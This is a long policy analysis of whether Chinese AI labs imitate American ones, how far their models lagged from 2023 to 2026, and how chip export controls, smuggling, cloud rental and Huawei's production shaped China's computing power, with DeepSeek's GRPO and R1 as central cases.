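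The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and for each question it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer 1 point if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, the program runs a set of tests. (A separate reward for using the right format is left aside here.)
3. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
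4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58, so training strongly reinforces the few right answers. Later in training the model may get 12 of the 16 right, and then each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every answer's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can solve some of the time.

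During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its work without being shown examples of how to do so. Its use of the word "wait" also suddenly increased. But DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions that training could then reward.

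R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within an answer. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base version, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and then rewarded correct answers as before. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 examples of correct reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and trained on all of them. In a final round, it also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

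### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with open weights and a licence that let anyone use it commercially. These are some of the scores that it published for R1 and for the December 2024 version of o1, in per cent except for the Codeforces rating:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
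| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

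R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but was behind on science and far behind on recalling facts. DeepSeek used OpenAI's published scores for o1 because the model was hard to access from mainland China. Small differences between the two models' scores therefore mean little.

V3's training text runs to July 2024, so it may also have included questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics test held early that year. DeepSeek removed passages that matched the test questions word for word, but conceded that its filter couldn't catch paraphrases. On a cleaner test, a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff, R1 scored 78.8%, against 67.6% for o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. DeepSeek had no figure for o1.

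Some support came from outside the company. On 24 January, R1 tied with o1 and a Google model for first place in the Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of replies. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. R1 also cost about 90% less to use than o1, according to Mok.

DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 throughout 2025. V3-0324, released in March, kept V3's size and design. A revised R1 came out in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. None of them drew nearly as much attention as R1 had in January.

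### The market on 27 January

Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, and its shares regained about 9% the next day. Roberts put the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Mok notes that DeepSeek's app had by then topped Apple's free-app chart in the United States and 51 other countries. Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, and also a positive development if it meant spending less for the same result.

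Roberts gave two reasons for the panic: investors had assumed that competitive models needed more computing power than DeepSeek seemed to have used, and they had underestimated Chinese competition. Neither reason has much to do with whether DeepSeek's ideas were original, since a perfect copy at a tenth of the price would have frightened Nvidia's shareholders just as much. The cost was not news either, because DeepSeek had published it a month earlier. The fall is better evidence of how little attention investors had paid to Chinese labs than of what those labs had achieved.

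### What was new and what others copied

Almost every part of V3 and R1 builds on earlier foreign work. Both are transformers, the type of model that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Mixtures of experts predate transformers, and DeepSeek cites Google's GShard as the conventional version it modified. It credits earlier papers for 8-bit training and for predicting several tokens at once. GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. Roberts wrote that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and had experimented with them.

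If using the transformer counts as imitation, OpenAI imitates too, since ChatGPT is also a transformer. A more useful test is whether DeepSeek made improvements that other researchers wanted, and the clearest case is GRPO, its reinforcement learning method. PPO, an earlier method, judges an answer with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that this cuts the number of large networks in memory from three to two. DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that the gain is mostly in efficiency. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning.

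Other researchers quickly adopted GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning (RL) method. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) treats it as one of the company's main contributions. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (January 2026), a paper on teaching a language model to play Go, calls it "a widely used RL method", and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also credits DeepSeek with it. These papers are all open research. The leading American companies keep most of their training methods private, so outsiders can't tell how much they took from DeepSeek.

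The dates also suggest that DeepSeek did not simply copy o1. DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI released o1. In its December report on V3, DeepSeek said it had already used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning, so it had a working version within about three months of o1. OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked but had not published its training method, so DeepSeek had to work out its own. DeepSeek then published that method and released six smaller models trained on R1's output. Two of those were versions of Meta's Llama, so by early 2025 ideas were moving in both directions between Chinese and American labs.

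An article in American Affairs reached a similar judgement, describing DeepSeek's technical advances as overstated but calling the belief that Chinese companies can only copy a "persistent myth".

### The distillation allegations

DeepSeek might also have depended on American work by training on the output of OpenAI's models. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of this, but it did not publish the evidence.

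DeepSeek addressed the issue in the revised R1 paper, writing that V3's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. V3 might therefore have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such text during the last part of the base model's training. This answer is partial because it covers only the base model, and OpenAI's complaint could equally apply to later training stages. For those, DeepSeek mostly describes using its own models and human annotators, which outsiders cannot verify.

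Even if the distillation accusation is true, it explains only part of R1. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and showed them summaries, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% through training that rewarded correct answers and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Distilled text could have improved the base model before this training, but how much is unknown.

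The allegations broadened in 2026. In April, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. The Chinese companies had allegedly used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to collect output on a large scale. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) faced the same charge. The bulletin also predicted a "high likelihood" that DeepSeek's next model, V4, would have learned from American models too.

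The evidence for this came largely from the accusers. The staff relied on an OpenAI memo reported by Reuters, a post by Anthropic and an article on the website Just Security, and they quoted no reply from the Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those companies, and the commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. The accusation may still be true, and a company is well placed to notice thousands of suspicious accounts in its own records. But those records can show only that someone collected the output, not how much a Chinese model improved because of it, which is what matters for the imitation premise.

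The allegations are hard to reconcile with the view that China would overtake the United States if the United States paused. If Chinese labs need a steady supply of answers from the best American models, they would run short when those models stopped improving. An undated blog post, *America First*, makes this argument and concludes that such labs could race to keep up but could not take the lead. The allegations give some support to what Toner, Xiao and Ding expected in 2023.

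### Verdict on the imitation premise

The premise was accurate for 2023. Liang described the companies around him much as Toner, Xiao and Ding had.

DeepSeek disproved the claim that Chinese labs could only imitate when it published GRPO in February 2024, almost a year before most people noticed. None of the writers examined in this report made the claim in that form. Gwern came closest, arguing that Chinese companies lacked the ambition to try anything that had not already worked in the West. R1 is only a partial counterexample, because DeepSeek committed to it after o1 had shown that the approach worked.

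The prediction that China would slow down if the West did and the Microsoft executive's opposite prediction are both **untestable** so far, because the West has not slowed down for long enough. DeepSeek's record makes the executive's prediction more plausible than it was in 2023, because a lab that can improve on PPO and build a reasoning model without a published recipe could still make progress during an American pause. Its progress would probably be slower without a model like o1 to aim at, and slower still if the distillation charges are true. Advocates of a pause can no longer assume that the United States would keep almost all of its lead.

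## How far Chinese models were behind, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Chinese researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind American ones. By 2026, most tests that measured the gap in months put it between four and eight, while some popular rankings placed the two countries almost level. The results differ mainly because people measured different things.

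### How to measure a gap in months

In the simplest case, the capability gap is the time between two release dates. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If R1 was the first Chinese model to match o1-preview, the gap was 130 days, or a little over four months.

R1's lag depends heavily on which American model it is compared with. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single number, R1 scores 139.3, above OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 and below the full version of o1 at 142.7. R1 came out 130 days after o1-mini, which was released on the same day as o1-preview, but only 34 days after o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December.

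One of these figures is too high and the other too low, because models improve in jumps and rarely get exactly the same score. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines. A simple version, a straight line from o1-mini to o1, reaches R1's score in late October 2024, about 87 days before R1's release. The data don't support that much precision, because Epoch's margin of error for R1, 136.9 to 141.2, overlaps with those for both OpenAI models.

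The size of the gap depends as much on the choice of test. R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on the AIME mathematics competition, which would make the gap 34 days. On SimpleQA, R1 scored far below o1, so by that test DeepSeek had not caught up.

Companies also have models before they release them. Epoch lists OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, as published on 20 December 2024 but released on 16 April 2025. OpenAI therefore had a much stronger model than o1 when R1 came out, but a comparison of released models omits it. DeepSeek also used an early R1 model internally before releasing R1, so the error affects both companies.

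### Fourteen months to match GPT-4

Epoch also compared the two countries' best models for each day from 2023 to December 2025. It measured how long ago the best American model had been at the level of the best Chinese model released by that day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

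The 14-month gap is the most direct test of the 2023 estimate. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was OpenAI's best model when Toner, Xiao and Ding published their article that June. The first Chinese model to pass it on Epoch's index came out in May 2024, so Chinese labs reached GPT-4's level in about half the time the researchers' lower figure implied.

But "two or three years behind" can also refer to the age of the American models that Chinese labs had matched. Ding thought they had matched GPT-3, which was three years old in June 2023. If no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, the researchers' estimate was reasonable in this sense. Epoch's index can't settle this because its data begin in January 2023, so the largest gap it could show that June was about five months.

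Both figures could be correct, because Chinese labs were getting faster at catching up. Someone deciding on a pause would need the forward-looking figure, which is the time until Chinese labs reached the current American level. If Chinese labs had continued at the same speed, a six-month pause in 2023 would have used up about 43% of a 14-month lead, compared with the 17% to 25% that the researchers' estimate implied.

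### Almost level in the votes

The *2026 AI Index Report*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Its evidence included scores from the voting website Chatbot Arena. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model there in February 2025, and the lead then changed hands several times. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7%.

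That percentage means very little, because Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. The Next Web (2026) gives the scores behind it as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the American lead from 2.7% to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

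The 39-point difference means the stronger side should win about 56% of the time, under the standard chess formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)). In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). A 300-point lead corresponds to winning about 85% of the time.

Voters' preferences had clearly changed a lot, but they are a poor guide to how well models do on hard tasks. Someone who asks for a holiday itinerary may like both replies without learning which model is better at finding security flaws in a web browser. The votes also don't measure how many months the weaker model would need to catch up.

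Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* also reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026. That gap is larger than the one between the countries' best models, so the best Chinese model in the ranking cannot have been open-weight.

Epoch AI also estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and in an earlier edition it estimated three. Neither figure measures China's lag, because the open-weight group includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and excludes Chinese models available only through the developer's own service, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

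### Tests that developers had not seen

Published tests can overstate the ability of a model that has trained on the questions or similar ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, therefore includes some unpublished tests in its evaluations. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

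CAISI's results, in per cent, show where the difference comes from:

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 74 | 72 | 79 |
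| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the first six tests, which would support DeepSeek's figure of two months. On the last three it was 14 to 17 points behind. The three mathematics tests barely distinguish the models, because every model scores above 90%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, the scores range from 44% to 78%.

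This pattern could mean that DeepSeek tuned V4 to well-known tests, or that V4 was worse at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the public mathematics tests made V4 look closer to the frontier than it was on harder work.

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school testing. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results. A model should solve a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and each extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

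The eight-month estimate depends partly on how CAISI weighted its subject areas. It weighted all five equally, so the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. Giving most of the weight to mathematics would produce a much shorter lag from the same data.

CAISI also has a possible conflict of interest, since it belongs to the government that restricts chip sales to China, and part of its job is to assess "adversary" AI. But it committed to its set of tests beforehand and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. Its earlier evaluations had similar results. In 2025, NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model yet, but still behind.

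The next large Chinese release, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on programming, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The improvement from eight months to six may not be real, because CAISI's tests for GLM-5.2 no longer included the abstract puzzles. The mathematics scores also depended on the instructions given to the model. CAISI used Z.ai's own, and without them the results were 5–10% lower.

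### Four to seven months on hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models' cyber skills in more depth. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

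It ran two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been out for seven months and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

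UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones. Because the two open-weight models were Chinese and the closed models American, its results can also be used to compare the countries, but only on hacking and only for these two Chinese models. The institute thought it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to maximize their performance. It also warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

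Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see.

A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented the British and American institutes' first hacking results. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing, which the best American models did in 20 cases on average and K3 did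 in none. K3 was a clear advance for a Chinese model, but the American lead in hacking was still large.

### The second half of 2026

The public rankings disagreed even more in the autumn. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed it "more or less at the frontier" on tests in which a model does programming work by itself. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. The gap had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

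By late November, the best American model was far ahead on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap had apparently grown from 3% to 28% in under two months.

That change may have little to do with a decline in Chinese models. Fable 5.2 was a new model, and the two rankings use different questions. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models, partly because it included a test of how often a model makes things up. Neither ranking measures how many months behind China was.

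Estimates in months changed much less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and guesses that the gap had grown since. It forecasts that the gap might reach up to nine months if American companies prevent distillation, and also cites tighter limits on renting chips as a cause. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to twelve months, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

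### Whether the gap closed

These are the measurements that give a lag in months, in order of date:

| Date | Chinese models | American comparison | Lag in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First model to pass GPT-4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | R1 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 | Epoch AI's scores |
| December 2025 | No model had yet passed o3 | o3, April 2025 | More than 8 | Epoch AI |
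| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 | CAISI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 | UK AISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Behind Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware |

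The lag shrank quickly between 2023 and R1, and has since gone up and down without approaching zero. Some of this movement comes from how the lag is measured. It grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly, so it is smaller just after a big Chinese release than just before. R1 produced one of the lowest figures and got most of the attention. Eleven months later, no Chinese model had passed o3, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

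A lag in months is also a poorer measure than it used to be of how much better the American models are, because progress sped up. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Chinese labs could halve their lag and still be just as far behind in ability, since 14 months at the slower rate amounts to 7 points and 7 months at the faster rate amounts to about 8.

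On this measure, China fell further behind in 2025, though many people concluded that year that it had caught up. R1 was about 3 points below o1 in January. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and no Chinese model had passed o3's 146.8, so the gap was at least 7 points.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, wrote *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* in late 2026. Qian thinks evaluations have consistently shown China months behind, while Americans still talk as if it were about to win. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

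### Verdict on the lag

The claim that China was "years, not months" behind **partly held**. Chinese labs took more than a year to match GPT-4, so Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that the American lead in June 2023 was large. The figure of two or three years may have described the models that Chinese labs had matched by then, but it failed to predict how long they would need to match GPT-4. By January 2025, when R1 came out, "years" was plainly out of date, including as a premise in arguments for a pause.

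The forecast that China was not poised to surge ahead has held so far. Chinese models have temporarily led some rankings, mostly those based on votes, but none led Epoch's index through the end of 2025, and none was at the frontier in the government tests of 2026.

Gwern's November 2024 guess that China would stay "just 6 months behind" came closest to the later measurements, although Gwern offered it as a deliberately extreme case. For models, the prediction that China would keep catching up but never lead held at six, twelve and eighteen months, unless a brief first place on Arena counts as leading.

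The claim that the gap has closed is no more accurate than the claim that it was years long. It is roughly true of Arena votes and of mathematics tests on which every good model scores above 90%. It **failed** on the private programming test and on hacking, where the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were far below the best American ones. In May 2025, Altman told Senator Cruz that the lead was "not a huge amount of time", which was vague but **held**. A six-month pause in 2026 could have used up most or all of a lead of four to eight months.

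## Whether chip export controls kept China out

Of the four premises, the chip shortage looked the likeliest to last. A rival can read a research paper in an afternoon, but needs years to build a chip factory. Eva_B relied on the shortage more than anyone else did, while Toner, Xiao and Ding counted it as one Chinese weakness among several. Written out in full, the argument has five links:

1. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of advanced chips.
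2. Chinese companies cannot buy those chips.
3. Chinese companies cannot make them either.
4. Chinese developers therefore cannot compete with American ones.
5. The gap will widen as American clusters grow.

### What the controls limited

The October 2022 rules blocked only chips that exceeded two limits, one on how fast a chip does arithmetic and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower links. Slow links are a handicap in training, when thousands of chips constantly share results.

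In October 2023 the United States closed this gap by tightening the limit on arithmetic. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but could read its memory very quickly. This made it poor for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic, but good for answering users' questions with a finished model, which depends more on memory because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text.

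ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use. It converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. These are its estimates for the main Nvidia chips that China bought legally:

| Chip | When China could buy it | What Nvidia had reduced | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
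| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | Nothing | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | Speed of links | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | Speed of links | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | Arithmetic speed | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the H800s in this estimate. The 2022 rules still allowed enough chips into China for dozens of clusters that size. The last column understates the H20's value because it measures only arithmetic performance.

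### The H200, which both governments held back

In December 2025 Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity American customers received for domestic use.

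By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added about as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was expected to produce in all of 2026.

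Most of the H200s did not arrive. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May, citing Reuters, that guidance from the Chinese government led companies to hold back from buying them. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese chips. It also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the H200s had to pass through American territory on the way.

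Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia can't have sold all of those in that quarter, since $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 a chip, so the Hong Kong figure either includes other sales or is too high.

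On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped selling AI chips to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. American controls had created China's chip shortage, but by 2026 the Chinese government was also keeping chips out.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Legal purchases account for only about a sixth of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count:

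| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

Estimates of chip smuggling are extremely uncertain. For 2024 alone, ChinaTalk uses a range of 17,500 to 780,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

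Trade records offer some independent support for claims of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch thinks the difference is consistent with smuggling, although it doesn't prove what was shipped.

Smuggled chips are also less useful than the same number of legal ones, because Nvidia won't service them when a large cluster develops faults. Gwern argued similarly in 2024 that chips scattered across many owners could not train a frontier model.

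Renting was the largest route and was mostly legal until late 2026. Chinese companies could use advanced chips in data centres abroad without importing them, as Toner, Xiao and Ding had pointed out in 2023. Much of this capacity was in South-East Asia, and the largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's computing power. ChinaTalk's numbers imply an increase of about 56%.

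ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. A reader objected that this delay does not prevent training. That seems right, because chips in a training run mainly exchange data with others in the same data centre, and a delay of a fraction of a second would not hinder engineers monitoring the run from Beijing. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a more likely obstacle.

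On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His reaction suggests that the companies had relied on remote access. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could never legally ship to China. They can't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them.

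A second ChinaTalk article estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need for the work they do, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its agreement with the earlier estimate depends on the assumption that companies use only 20% of their total capacity, which raised the calculated minimum of 558,000 to 2.8 million. If they used 40%, the same method would give 1.4 million.

### What Huawei can make

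An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply the die with data. China had trouble making both. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. Huawei obtained the dies even though the United States had cut it off from TSMC during Trump's first term. Before controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies also stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips.

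The "Chinese-made" row in the table above is therefore partly foreign. Epoch expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that it expected Huawei to make that year, only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
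| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Analysts disagree about the main bottleneck. Chan (2026) told a House committee, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that it was a lack of factory capacity for advanced logic dies. Without ASML's best chipmaking machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to build up fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises costs. But SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. If that is even roughly right, memory is the tighter limit.

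Epoch estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, about 26 times as much. Nvidia makes roughly four times as many chips, and each is several times faster. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the rated arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would have been much further behind Nvidia. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM and got 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's HBM lead to fall to 11 times as Chinese memory factories expand, and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times as its chips improve, for a gap of about 100 times. Epoch thinks Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories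 could supply.

Software is another problem. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

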